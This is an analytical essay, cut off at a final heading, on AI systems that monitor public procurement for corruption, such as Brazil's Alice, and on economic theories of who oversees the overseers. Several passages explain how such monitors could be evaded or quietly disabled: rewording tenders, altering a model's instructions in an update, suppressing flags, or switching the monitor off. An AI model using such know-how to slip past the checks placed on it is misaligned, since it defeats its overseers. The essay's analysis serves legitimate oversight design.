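# AI monitoring of governments and firms: can it be incorruptible, and who audits it?

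## What AI monitors do and what being incorruptible would require

An AI monitor is a computer system that examines the records or conduct of a public body or a company and reports suspected wrongdoing. Governments, audit courts and competition authorities run such systems, very often to check public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building works. Procurement involves a lot of money, and a buyer can quietly favour one supplier, for example by writing a specification that only that supplier can meet or by demanding a certificate that the law does not require. *ALICE*, an account of Brazil's main procurement monitor by Borges, Belga and colleagues, staff of the office that runs it, puts the country's public purchases at roughly 10% of GDP, or R$633 billion a year. The office has about 1,157 people for audit work, and some 500 tender notices appear every day.

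Monitors are supposed to ease what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal needs an agent to act on its behalf, but cannot fully see what the agent does and knows that the agent's interests differ from its own. For example, a ministry that sends an official to buy computers wants good machines at a fair price. The official may want that too, but may also want the supplier to hire a nephew. The ministry can see the contract and the invoice, but not the phone call in which the official asks for the job. It can pay the official well, threaten punishment, or appoint somebody to watch. But the watcher is also an agent, whose interests may differ from the ministry's too, and this is a large part of why people find an automated monitor attractive.

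### One tender, from notice to sanction

In 2021 Serpro, the Brazilian federal government's data-processing company, held an electronic tender for notebook computers. Alice, a monitor whose name abbreviates the Portuguese for "analyser of tenders, contracts and notices", produced a flag, a report that the tender looked suspicious. The Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), the federal government's internal audit and anti-corruption office, conceived Alice in 2014 and is its operator, the body that runs the monitor and can change it or switch it off. CGU's auditors judged the flag well founded. *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, an evaluation by Dantas and Martins, two of CGU's own auditors, describes the case. Every tender Alice covers takes the same route, and different people can change the outcome along the way.

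Alice starts by downloading notices, terms of reference and other documents from the official gazette and from the purchasing portals of the federal government, two state-controlled banks and the oil company Petrobras. Power at this stage lies with the purchasing staff who draft the notices and the bidders who supply prices and company details. The portals' administrators also have some, as does whoever decides which portals Alice covers. If nobody enters a purchase in any of those portals, the monitor never receives it.

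Alice runs its audit tests on the new material twice a day. Borges and colleagues count 37 tests and 46 government databases against which Alice can check a tender. CGU's staff write the tests, and a group of procurement specialists called the Alice Commission validates them and proposes new ones. CGU also reviews results periodically and switches off the tests that perform worst. This is good routine maintenance, and Borges and colleagues credit it with reducing false alarms, but it also lets a handful of people stop Alice from checking for a given kind of wrongdoing.

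The results then go by e-mail to more than 900 people at 312 bodies. When Borges and colleagues broke down the list at the end of 2024, 44.6% of users worked at CGU, 29.4% at bodies that CGU does not audit, and 26.1% at bodies that it does. So about a quarter of the users worked at the agencies and firms that Alice monitors. CGU has since built Alice into the federal purchasing system so that public managers can spot possible problems in their own tenders. CGU's *Relatório de Gestão 2025* credits the change with contributing to 70 financial benefits worth R$2.98 billion (the operator's own figure). This is the right design for an honest buyer who has made a drafting mistake, but a dishonest buyer could use the same alerts to learn which wording doesn't trigger them.

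Next a person decides whether to investigate. The most critical flags automatically open a task in CGU's audit system; for the rest, an auditor reads the alert and judges whether it deserves more work. Dantas and Martins cite CGU figures showing that Alice sent 1,276 alerts in 2020 and the office opened 77 preventive audits based on them, about one for every 17 alerts. Sometimes the person deciding works for the monitored party. In 2025, internal auditors at the Ministério da Defesa, the defence ministry, used Alice's analysis as the starting point for advisory work on tenders and contracts.

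Alice does not punish anyone. A well-founded flag usually leads to a change in the tender. In 2019, CGU intervened in 41 tenders, after which federal bodies revoked 9, suspended 15 and adjusted 11. Penalties for individuals depend on other institutions. According to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, reports from a separate CGU programme that audits municipalities go to the federal audit court, the federal police and the town's own legislature. Any of these can act on a report or ignore it, and some do act. *Audits and Bureaucratic Corruption*, a study of 15 years of randomised audits and the careers of 1.1 million municipal cabinet members, finds that audits increase career interruptions and suggests on this basis that they are relatively effective at punishing corrupt bureaucrats.

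Someone who wants to get a corrupt tender through this process needs to win over only one of these people, who need not be someone who works with the software.

### Rules, risk scores and language models

Alice mostly applies fixed rules. One group of tests searches the text of a notice for wording that tends to restrict competition. Another queries government databases to check, for instance, whether a bidder appears on the register of suspended and disreputable companies. Rules like these make the monitor much easier to audit, because when a test fires, an auditor can point to the clause or register entry that triggered it. But they can detect only the problems that whoever wrote them thought of.

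Statistical risk scores are based on patterns in past data. Alice includes one such test, for overpricing, which uses past government purchases to set a normal price range for an item, given the quantity, place, unit of supply and description. A purer example is Cérebro, which Brazil's competition authority, Cade, developed to find cartels. Its statistical tests look for signs of bid-rigging, such as companies that take turns winning, losing bids submitted only for show, and rival proposals with similar wording or matching file metadata. Dantas and Martins report that its use in a 2018 operation revealed suspicious behaviour by 13 companies, evidence of collusion in 50 tenders, and signs of coordination in more than 4,700. Researchers have also built scores for people. *Predicting Politicians' Misconduct* trains machine-learning models to predict corruption in Colombian municipalities from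 the disciplinary prosecutions of their mayors.

Large language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to read and write language, can follow instructions in ordinary words. An operator can describe favouritism in a paragraph and ask whether a document contains it, without supplying a list of forbidden phrases or a table of past cases. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) built a small monitor that works this way. They had AI agents play government institutions in a simulation, cut the transcripts into 28,112 segments, and gave each segment to a separate language model that acted as judge. The judge recorded whether it detected corruption, the category and severity, and its confidence. A segment counted as a failure only if the judge detected corruption and its scores for severity, confidence and a weighted total all passed fixed thresholds.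 The researchers compared the judge with human readers on 200 segments and found substantial agreement, though the judge was slightly less likely to flag corruption. This is a reasonable check on a simulation, but real procurement files, written by people with something to hide, are a harder test.

Audit offices also use conversational AI to assist their staff rather than to do the monitoring itself. Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU (2025), offers its staff ChatTCU, a chatbot that answers questions about case law, regulations and administrative services and can run AI agents to automate tasks.

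China also uses AI to look for corruption in public bidding, according to a 2026 Reuters report. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru cite the report among their examples of governments that already use AI in narrow administrative functions. This is evidence that the practice is spreading, but not that it works.

Brazil had AI monitors well before it had rules for them. *CGU cobra regras obrigatórias e transparência para uso de inteligência artificial* (Nogueira, 2026) reported in November that a CGU audit had found the regulation of AI across federal bodies weak and fragmented. On 2 December CGU adopted a policy for its own systems. The policy makes human supervision compulsory and gives systems already in operation 180 days to comply, according to *CGU institui política de IA e preserva propriedade das soluções tecnológicas* (Queiroz, 2026). CGU had conceived Alice some twelve years earlier, though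 technical and organisational limits interrupted the project temporarily in 2016.

### The case for the machine

Unlike a human inspector, software has no relatives, career or bank account, so it can't take a bribe. Albania's government has made the best-known claim of this kind for Diella, its virtual minister for procurement, promising tenders "100%" free of corruption, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate*. But the inability to take bribes is only part of the argument, and perhaps the smaller part.

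Coverage may matter more. CGU's auditors could not read 500 notices a day carefully, so without a machine someone has to choose which ones to read, and a supplier might bribe them to influence that choice. A monitor that reads every notice removes the choice. It also applies the same test to every supplier, including a minister's favourite, and does so early. Borges and colleagues say that an audit prompted by an Alice alert can take as little as 8 days, while a conventional audit averages 400. The agency can still cancel the tender after 8 days, but the supplier has usually been paid by the time a conventional audit ends.

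A lottery also keeps family ties out of the choice of whom to audit. Brazil relied on one for years. From 2003, the federal comptroller's office (CGU) drew about 50 to 60 municipalities at random in each round and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each to examine how it had spent federal money. If the draw was honest, nobody could bribe officials to keep a town out of it. But a lottery wastes visits on clean towns, so a good test of an AI monitor is whether it finds more corruption than a lottery does with the same number of auditors.

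Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, tested this on the results of those lotteries. They matched 797 variables from the annual budgets of Brazilian municipalities with what auditors had found in 1,481 towns between 2003 and 2009. A town counted as corrupt if the auditors had reported severe irregularities such as illegal procurement, fraud, favouritism or over-invoicing, and 42% of towns met that definition at their first audit. The researchers then trained a gradient-boosted classifier, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained it on four-fifths of the audited sample and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until each fifth had served as the test.

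The model was right in 72% of cases, while always answering "not corrupt" would have been right in 58%. The AUC is a more informative measure. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen corrupt town above a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.777 and a standard logistic regression only 0.568, so most of the signal seems to lie in combinations of budget items that a simple weighted sum does not capture.

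Ash and colleagues then simulated a change of policy. CGU had been auditing about 203 towns a year out of 5,563. Suppose it had audited the 203 with the highest predicted risk:

| | Lottery | Highest predicted risk | Highest risk, equal audit rate for each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited towns found corrupt | 46.6% | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Yearly chance of an audit for a corrupt town | 3.6% | 6.7% | 6.6% |

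By the paper's count, the agency would have caught about 168 corrupt towns a year instead of 95, or the same 95 with only 111 audits. (The rounded figures don't quite match, since 85.6% of 203 is nearer 174.) Plain targeting would have audited some parties' mayors more often than others', which is a political concern, but the last column shows that forcing the rates to be equal reduced detection very little. *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (Ash, Galletta and Giommoni, 2025), the published version, also reports that targeting finds almost twice as many corrupt towns for the same number of audits.

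The percentages in the table are the stronger evidence because they come from real audit findings. The paper's second set of figures, showing 91.9% under targeting, deserves less weight because it is based on the assumption that the model's own predictions are correct. The researchers also tested whether the gains depended on the model recognising particular towns, since different budget years of the same town could appear in both the training and the test data. When they held out whole towns, the gains were statistically the same.

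Ash and colleagues raise the bigger reservations themselves. The study was a simulation on past data, and no auditor visited a town because the model had picked it. Random selection is also a weak baseline. Experienced auditors would surely beat it, but no comparable data show by how much, so the study cannot establish that the model beats a good human auditor. The mayors in the data also did not know that a model would analyze their budgets. CGU did begin choosing some towns by a risk score in 2016, after the study period. Even in the simulation, a corrupt town would have faced an audit about once in fifteen years.

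### Three things that "incorruptible" can mean

An AI monitor could be called incorruptible because it has no interest that a bribe could appeal to, because the people who control it cannot make it serve their own ends, or because the people it watches cannot mislead it. The arguments for the first claim are good, but they give very little support to the other two.

Software has no interests that a bribe could serve, so an AI monitor can't itself be paid to look away, as a human inspector can. It may still fail to do what the public wants. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) apply the principal-agent problem to AI systems in public administration and find that most of it remains when the agent is an AI system. Such a system has no intentions and so no motive to shirk, but its outputs can still diverge from the principal's goals because of biased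 training data, errors in the model's specification or a badly defined objective. The principal may also find it harder to see what is going on, since many AI systems are difficult to interpret even for technically trained administrators. This analysis seems right but incomplete, because human agents are still involved alongside the AI system.

Incorruptible therefore has a second meaning, that the people who control the monitor cannot misuse it. This would have to rule out collusion, in which the operator hides wrongdoing in return for a benefit, and capture, in which an overseer gradually comes to serve those it should oversee, with or without a bribe. Being software does not protect a monitor from either. A footnote in the 2021 paper by Ash and colleagues shows how easy misuse may be. An agency that wanted to find as little corruption as possible could run the same model and audit the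 towns ranked lowest. Only 3% of its audits would find corruption. The model would be just as accurate and no more open to bribery, and the agency could truthfully say that it used AI to choose its audits.

The third meaning concerns the mayors, buyers and bidders who produce the records. The monitor would have to withstand false invoices, budgets rearranged to look innocent, and tender notices reworded to avoid triggering any test. Ash and colleagues warn that once targeting begins, the existing model may make errors that favour savvier mayors, and a mayor who learns that his town has a low score might steal more. They recommend keeping some random audits alongside the targeted ones, partly so that towns that are good at fooling the model still face some risk, and partly to provide new findings for updating it.

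Measures that guard against a corrupt operator can make the monitor easier to evade. If CGU published a risk model in full, outsiders could check that nobody had quietly exempted a friendly town, but mayors could also see which budget lines to avoid. Keeping the model secret makes evasion harder but requires the public to trust the operator. According to Ash and colleagues, full publication strengthens deterrence for forms of corruption where the official has no easy substitute for the suspicious transaction, and weakens it for forms where he can move the money to another budget line.

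Finally, a monitor could be incorruptible in all three senses and still be wrong. Dantas and Martins examined the 17 alerts that Alice produced in 2021 for three state technology and telecommunications companies, including Serpro, and found 76.4% of them unfounded. The alert on the notebook tender was one of the few that were justified; those on tenders for LED lamps and lift maintenance were not. This small sample, chosen for convenience and not at random, is weak evidence about Alice's general error rate, and a screening tool can be worth having even if most of its flags are wrong. But the study gives no sign that anyone had bribed, bent or deceived anything to produce the false alarms, which came from imprecise tests.

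People can also misread a monitor's output. The news site Metrópoles linked 35,000 Alice alerts to signs of irregularity under President Lula's government. CGU replied that the alerts were automated risk signals, that a single purchase could set off several, and that the great majority ended in clarifications or administrative adjustments, according to Brasil 247's *CGU desmente reportagem e esclarece que alertas do sistema ALICE não indicam*. The correction was fair about what an alert means, but CGU operates the monitor and is part of the government that the alerts concerned.

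## Why adding another guard does not end the problem

Somebody could watch CGU to guard against its conflict of interest, but that person may need watching too. Economists have long argued about whether such a chain of watchers can end. Nearly all of their work is about human guards, who like money and dislike effort. It helps to see where those two traits cause trouble before replacing the guard with a machine.

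### Juvenal, Plato and the moves that the rules leave out

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards themselves. He was writing about husbands who put their wives under guard, which doesn't help if the guards can't be trusted. Plato had taken the opposite view some five centuries earlier. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that a guardian of the city is the last person who should get drunk, and Glaucon replies that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The economist Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize for work on designing rules that hold up when people pursue their own interests. He built his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), around this disagreement. He says that a glance at the newspapers is enough to show that leaders and officials need oversight, and he thinks the real question is how far oversight can work.

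Economists often describe an institution as a game whose rules list the permitted moves. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only his own move. Hurwicz disagrees with some economists who conclude that rules with such an equilibrium enforce themselves, because they consider only the legal moves. A purchasing officer can choose among several honest ways of running a tender, but he can also leak the rival bids to a friend. Hurwicz calls the game that includes illegal moves the "true game", and says enforcement succeeds when it makes those moves less attractive than the legal ones. He does not require this to hold regardless of what everyone else does, since a normally law-abiding person may well cheat once all the others are cheating.

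Guards can also break the rules, by sleeping on duty or taking bribes, so they seem to need a second level of guards, who would need a third. Hurwicz observes that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Having each guard watch several people helps only up to a point, because guards have limited time and attention.

Still, many rules hold reasonably well in practice, and Hurwicz suggests several reasons. Some enforcement needs no guard, such as spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by an unauthorised exit, though he considers such devices perhaps the least important case. He gives more weight to people he calls intervenors, whose own ethical standards rule out corruption and who have the power, money or public respect to discourage it in others. He says some judges are like this, and that well-run societies try to pick their judges and rulers from such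 people.

Voters can also end the chain. If the supervisors of a corrupt agency hold elected office, citizens can vote them out, which gives the supervisors a reason to discipline their staff. This argument surely holds for scandals large enough to reach the front page. It is less convincing for corruption in a tender for notebook computers, because voters would have to hear about it and then care about it more than everything else on the ballot.

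Ambition sometimes leads unelected officials to expose corruption too. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests, which advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame. They may have been no more virtuous than the people they caught, but they stood to gain more from exposing the scheme than from joining it. Hurwicz doesn't claim that self-interest always has this effect.

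Hurwicz's neatest suggestion is to arrange the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Hurwicz says this works if watching somebody is enough to make him truthful, but that condition assumes most of what needs proving. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, argues that the circle looks vulnerable to collusion, partly because each guard has some indirect control over the person who watches him. If guard 3 threatens to report guard 2, guard 2 can ask guard 1 to make trouble for guard 3. Real institutions also rarely let people monitor their own monitors.

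### Tests to which the principal already knows the answer

David Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010 working paper; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012) proposes a scheme with a single guard. It starts with Ann, a restaurant owner who has no time to check the till herself, so she hires Bob to compare it with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting no mismatch, he will make that report without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but he has no reason to count either.

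In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz answered this problem by proposing that the monitor keep the firm's profit. Rahman replies that such a monitor gains by reporting that the workers did badly, because he pays them with his own money. Auditors who kept a share of every fine would face a similar temptation.

Rahman's own solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

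Suppose Ann tests Bob by taking money on 5% of nights, and a count always reveals the shortage. If Bob never counts and reports "no mismatch" every night, he is right 95% of the time. He avoids the effort of counting every night but is penalized on only one night in twenty, so the penalty must exceed 20 times the value he puts on that effort (1 ÷ 0.05) to make counting worthwhile. If he values the effort of one count at $2, he must stand to lose more than $40 whenever he misses a planted shortage. If Ann tests him on only 1% of nights, the figure rises to $200. Rare tests cause little disruption but need heavy penalties, and there is a limit to how large a penalty anyone can impose on a clerk.

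Bob could also report a mismatch every night, but he would be wrong 95% of the time, so a penalty just above the cost of a count would stop him. Rahman's formal version, in which a monitor called Robinson watches a worker called Friday, has the same uneven payments. Suppose the owner secretly tells Friday to shirk 5% of the time. Robinson then earns 20 times the cost of looking for correctly reporting shirking, and about 1.05 times that cost for correctly reporting work. These amounts leave him exactly indifferent between looking and resting, so slightly larger ones make him look. The owner seldom pays the large sum, so the average payment is only about twice the cost of looking.

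Ann doesn't need a second clerk to check Bob, because on test nights she already knows the right answer. Rahman also addresses the worry that Bob might find a shortcut. If the shortcut would sometimes produce different reports from an honest count, Ann can design payments that discourage it. If it would produce the same reports whatever anyone does, it detects theft as well as counting does, so Ann doesn't need to prevent it. This is a good answer to Juvenal, and organisations were using versions of it long before the theory existed. In the United States, the agency that employs airport inspectors superimposes images of bombs on their screens, and an audit office could similarly add invented tenders to an AI monitor's queue.

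Taken literally, the contract does not reward Bob for finding a real theft. If a waiter robs the till on a night when Ann took nothing, an honest Bob reports a mismatch and loses his wage. In the theory this hardly matters, because good monitoring deters the waiter. But a government that wants to catch actual corruption would also have to pay for real discoveries, and would need a way to verify them.

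The more serious difficulty is collusion. Rahman concedes that his contracts do not prevent it. Friday, the worker, can tell Robinson, the monitor, what the owner asked him to do, and then neither needs to make any effort. With only one worker, Rahman finds no way to stop Robinson from buying this information, though he says that a second worker makes a collusion-proof contract possible. Strulovici points out that the principal and the monitored agent can also collude. Suppose a minister takes a bribe to let a supplier rig a tender, and leaves that tender off the list of tests. Under the literal contract, an inspector who reports the tender loses his pay. Rahman's remedy for a principal who might cheat to save on wages is to make the workers and the monitor pay one another, so that the principal's own account always balances. This does not deter a principal who is bribed by a supplier.

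### A chain of guards who can bribe one another

Strulovici asks what happens if society keeps adding guards and neighbouring guards can make deals. In his model, a mayor may or may not steal, and an auditor can investigate him at a cost c or do nothing. If the mayor is guilty, an investigation proves it with probability λ. The auditor then either accuses the mayor, with or without evidence, or says that he found nothing. If he accuses the mayor, an inspector may investigate whether he had proof. If she accuses the auditor of making it up, another guard investigates her, and the chain continues for as long as each guard accuses the one before.

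Anybody who makes an accusation collects a reward and the person accused pays a fine. But a guard who discovers wrongdoing can offer to keep quiet for a bribe. Strulovici shows that guard n will report honestly only if

Rₙ ≥ Pₙ₋₁ + αₙ₊₁Pₙ

Here Rₙ is the guard's reward, Pₙ₋₁ is the fine on the person she has caught, Pₙ is the fine she would pay herself, and αₙ₊₁ is the chance that the next guard wrongly accuses her. Suppose an inspector catches an auditor in a lie that carries a fine of 100, and the inspector faces a 10% risk of a false accusation that would also cost her 100. Her reward must be at least 110 to rule out a bribe that benefits both of them. If it were 80, honesty would be worth 70 to her, while her silence would be worth 100 to the auditor, so any bribe between 70 and 100 would leave both better off.

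So the inspector's reward must be large, but a large reward tempts her to accuse an innocent auditor without investigating. To deter her, the expected fine for a baseless accusation must be at least as large as the reward. Because the next guard doesn't always investigate honestly, and sometimes misses the lie when he does, the fine itself must be larger than her reward. The next guard's reward must then be at least as large as that fine, or the inspector will bribe him. Each guard therefore needs a bigger reward than the one before.

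Strulovici works out how much bigger. If society can pay no more than some ceiling R̄ for an accusation, honest monitoring requires every reward to be at least G times the previous one, where

G = 1 / (λc/R̄ + 1 − c/R̄)

The ratio c/R̄ enters because a guard will investigate honestly only if the next one does so with at least that probability. When an investigation succeeds half the time and costs a tenth of the ceiling, G is 1/0.95, or about 1.053. A reward that starts at c, the least that could cover the cost of an investigation, then has to grow tenfold to reach the ceiling, and passes it after 45 levels at the latest. Other values give longer chains:

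| Chance that an investigation succeeds (λ) | Cost as a share of the ceiling (c/R̄) | Minimum growth per level (G) | Levels until the reward passes the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.053 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.010 | 230 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.005 | 919 |

No government has 45 levels of inspectors, but the problem still affects the lower levels. A guard at the level where the money runs out has no reason to investigate honestly. The guard below her then knows that an honest report and an invented one will be treated the same, so he has no reason to make the effort either. The same reasoning applies at every lower level, down to the auditor who was supposed to check the mayor. Strulovici's theorem states that if rewards have any upper limit and investigations sometimes fail, then in every equilibrium without collusion nobody in the chain investigates honestly.

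The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on strong assumptions about the guards. They must reason through dozens of rounds that will almost certainly never happen, since each round takes place only if the previous guard makes an accusation. They must have no scruples, and any two neighbouring guards must be able to strike a deal. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically, like Hurwicz's intervenors.

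The result also has a gap that a reformer might use. In the basic model, a guard who accuses nobody is safe from investigation, which is strange for a theory of corruption because a corrupt auditor usually reports that all is well. Strulovici sketches an extension in which every guard faces investigation. The theorem then holds if the chance of exposing a baseless accusation and the chance of exposing laziness or a cover-up add up to less than one, for instance if both are below one half. If the sum is above one, the proof no longer rules out honest monitoring, but it doesn't establish that honest monitoring will happen.

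### Hiding the price of a bribe

Strulovici's guards know what their neighbours stand to gain from honesty, and therefore how large a bribe must be. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) propose removing this knowledge by varying how much inspectors have to lose and keeping the amounts secret.

Suppose a supplier gains 100 by rigging a tender and pays a penalty of 200 if an inspector reports him. The government discovers one false report in four and dismisses the inspector responsible. If it pays all inspectors the same wage, that wage has to be 400 more than they could earn elsewhere to make bribery unprofitable. An inspector who lies then expects to lose 100 (a quarter of 400), so the supplier would have to give him the whole profit as a bribe.

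Now suppose that only half the inspectors receive the extra 400, the other half receive nothing extra, and the supplier can't tell which kind he has met. If he offers slightly more than 100, any inspector will accept, but the bribe uses up his profit. If he offers less, the better-paid half refuse and report him, which costs him 100 on average and also cancels his profit. Rigging the tender is no longer profitable, and the average premium has fallen from 400 to 200. Ortner and Chassang derive the cheapest arrangement, in which half the inspectors still get nothing extra and the others receive varying amounts up to 400, for an average of about 123. In their simple model, the saving exceeds half whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain from the crime.

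They compare this with Operation Ampscam in New York City, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who knows some inspectors are police officers has to treat every inspector as a risk.

Ortner and Chassang acknowledge that the remedy has limits. Suppliers are already unsure how much a given inspector dislikes taking bribes. If strong reluctance is more common than weak reluctance, cutting some inspectors' pay makes more of them willing to take bribes than raising others' pay deters, and a uniform wage works better. The government must also stick to its plan, although it would save money by quietly putting everybody on the low wage, and inspectors must be unable to prove what they earn. Many inspectors will also find unequal pay for the same job unfair. Varying how closely the government scrutinises each inspector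 would have much the same effect as varying pay, without disadvantaging honest inspectors.

Ortner and Chassang also show why it is hard to tell from reports whether any of this has worked. After inspectors' pay changes, the number of crimes they report can rise or fall whether actual crime rises or falls. More reports may mean more crime, or more inspectors refusing bribes. The paper gets around this by comparing inspectors who already face different incentives. If those with a certain pattern of incentives report more crime while suppliers' behaviour stays the same, a small move towards that pattern reduces crime. The number of flags an AI monitor produces is hard to interpret for similar reasons.

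### What changes when one of the guards is a machine

None of these economists was writing about AI monitors, so applying their models to one is an inference. They assume that the guard wants something, which is the assumption a machine most clearly changes. Ortner and Chassang's inspectors need extra pay only because suppliers can offer them bribes. If bribery is impossible, the supplier in their model is deterred at no extra cost, so an unbribable monitor would save the entire premium in the example. In Strulovici's chain, such a monitor would have no reason to hide what it had found. This advantage is the best theoretical argument for AI monitors.

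In this respect an AI monitor partly resembles Hurwicz's intervenor. But an intervenor can also discourage other people's corruption, while Alice can send an e-mail that an auditor may ignore. An intervenor's honesty is also their own, whereas a monitor's behaviour depends on how its operator has set it up. That makes the monitor more like the spikes in the car park, which slash everybody's tyres unless the owner lowers them for a friend.

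So the supplier offers the bribe to the operator instead. In Strulovici's terms, the operator now takes the guard's place in the chain, and the same condition applies: honesty must be worth at least as much to the operator as silence is to the supplier. An operator on a fixed salary earns nothing extra from a flag, so only scruples or the fear of discovery will make him refuse the bribe.

Replacing hundreds of inspectors with a single AI monitor could make some things worse. Ortner and Chassang's remedy relies on a supplier not knowing what sort of inspector he will meet. With a single monitor, he no longer has to guess. He needs to find one official with access to the software, and that official may be able to suppress flags on every tender the supplier enters. But one official is much easier to watch closely than several hundred, and the government could pay for this with the money it saves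 on inspectors' wages.

Machines may also make investigations cheaper and more reliable, which are both variables in Strulovici's formula. As the table shows, both changes lengthen the chain a great deal, but neither changes the basic model's conclusion, because the theorem holds for any positive cost and any detection rate below 100%. In the extension, however, the proof would no longer apply if automated checks exposed both baseless accusations and cover-ups more than half the time. This leaves open whether they could do so when the person under investigation controls the records.

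Rahman's tests serve a different purpose when the monitor is software. Software doesn't skip checks to save effort, so there is no point in paying it to do them. A planted case can still show that the monitor has stopped working or that somebody has tampered with it, provided that the person who might tamper can't recognise the tests.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) asks whether the usual tools for controlling human agents would work on AI agents in general, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Employers and regulators rely on bonuses, fines, dismissal and reputation, which work because people care about money, freedom and what others think of them. An AI agent does not care about any of these by default, so the indifference to money that makes a monitor hard to bribe also makes it hard to discipline. Programming an agent to value its own resources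 would be a poor solution, because it would recreate the conflicts of interest that make human agents hard to trust.

Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. A dishonest chief executive knows what shareholders want and does something else, whereas an AI agent often fails because it can't do the task, especially when the task is unlike anything in its training data. A monitor trained on construction contracts may be bad at reading software contracts, and no bonus or fine will fix that.

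Kolt is wary of using AI systems to oversee other AI systems, because the overseers are open to the same risks as the agents they watch. If people trust the arrangement and stop checking for themselves, a failure could do wide and lasting damage. This is Juvenal's regress with incompetence, rather than bribery, as the cause of failure. Kolt does see one advantage over human agents, since developers can design AI agents to record their activities automatically and in detail. A human inspector who takes a bribe leaves no such record. But somebody still has to read the AI agent's records and be free to act on them.

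Wuttke and colleagues pay more attention to what happens to the government that delegates. Besides the difficulty of understanding how an AI system reaches its outputs, they identify problems of contestability and dependency. Citizens and officials may have no practical way to challenge a decision, even where the rules provide for human oversight. As an administration replaces staff with software, it also loses expertise, and going back becomes expensive even if the system performs badly.

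A survey experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom tested how the public reacts to these problems. Participants read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare approvals and bail decisions, handled either by officials or with AI. When the text mentioned only the benefits of AI, trust in government rose moderately, but people also felt less in control. When it added a warning about dependency, 81.6% felt they lacked control, compared with 45.4% of those who had read about human officials. The experiment did not cover corruption monitors, and it measured how people feel just after reading a warning, which is weak evidence of how much control a government loses. Still, it suggests that catching more fraud would not be enough to make an AI monitor acceptable to the public.

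Dependency matters for the regress as well as for public opinion. Standard principal-agent theory assumes a single principal who can set the contract's terms and end it. Wuttke and colleagues point out that governments often buy AI systems from outside vendors on terms they only partly control, and find those terms harder to change once the software has replaced their own experts. The vendor then becomes another guard that someone has to watch. If the monitor stops flagging a favoured supplier, a ministry that no longer employs anyone able to read a tender will struggle to tell whether the supplier has reformed or somebody has changed the monitor.

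## Who runs the monitor and can switch it off

A ministry that can no longer review its own tenders depends on whoever operates the monitor. The same body often commissions, hosts and updates the system, decides which records go in, sees the flags first, and can suppress them or switch the system off. An honest operator needs most of these powers to keep the monitor working, so abuse of them can be hard to tell from maintenance.

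### Seven powers and how to spot their abuse

When commissioning the monitor, the operator chooses who will build it and which public bodies it will cover. A corrupt operator could hire a firm that also sells to those bodies, or leave a friendly ministry out of the specification. If the contract is public, outsiders can see how many firms bid for it and check which bodies that spend money are left out. The government can prevent both checks by classifying the contract.

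Whoever hosts the monitor runs the computers it works on. An administrator with access to those computers can read, copy or alter the results, and people outside may never notice. The best clue would be a pattern of coincidences, such as suppliers repeatedly correcting their paperwork the day before an auditor visits. Hosting can also give power to companies that the government doesn't control. Jukni, in *Technological Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a state can make wide use of AI while others control the models, processors and cloud services from abroad. A minister could stop the monitor, but so could a cloud company by suspending the account.

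Every monitor needs updating, because laws, prices and document formats change. But an update can also stop the monitor from flagging one kind of offence or one company, and with a language model a small change to its instructions might be enough. Outsiders might see flags for specifications tailored to one bidder fall sharply in the week of the update, although buyers were writing specifications much as before. An update that successfully cut false alarms would produce the same fall. To tell the two apart, somebody would have to run the old and new versions on the same tenders. That is possible only if the operator has kept the old version and can show that it is the real one, for instance with a published fingerprint.

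The operator can also keep a tender from being checked by never entering it into the monitor. This is the easiest abuse to check for because it only requires counting. If the official gazette carries 500 notices one day and the monitor's log lists 480, anyone can ask about the other 20 without knowing how the monitor works. Counting doesn't help with purchases that the gazette never lists.

An official who sees a flag before anyone else can sell the supplier a warning, giving it time to tidy up the file, or ask for money to keep quiet. If this happened, outsiders would see buyers amend or withdraw tenders shortly before an audit, but honest buyers who spot a mistake do this too. CGU e-mails Alice's results to more than 900 people, which makes it hard for any one of them to hold a flag back but gives many more people the chance to pass on a warning.

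Suppressing a flag is probably the hardest abuse to detect, because operators have good reasons to close most flags. In 2020, CGU opened 77 audits from 1,276 Alice alerts. Suppose an official had closed ten alerts to protect a friend's company. If auditors had picked alerts at random, those ten would have led to 0.6 audits on average, so the year's total would have looked normal without them. To find the abuse, somebody would have to review the closed alerts one by one, with a record of who closed each and why.

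Switching the monitor off is the crudest abuse and the easiest to see, as long as the public knew that the monitor was running and roughly how much it produced. An operator who expects awkward questions can get much the same effect by letting a licence lapse, leaving a fault unrepaired or announcing that the pilot has ended. If the operator publishes only the wrongdoing that the monitor finds, then when nothing is published, people outside can't tell whether the monitor has stopped working or the government has done nothing wrong.

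### Diella's promotion

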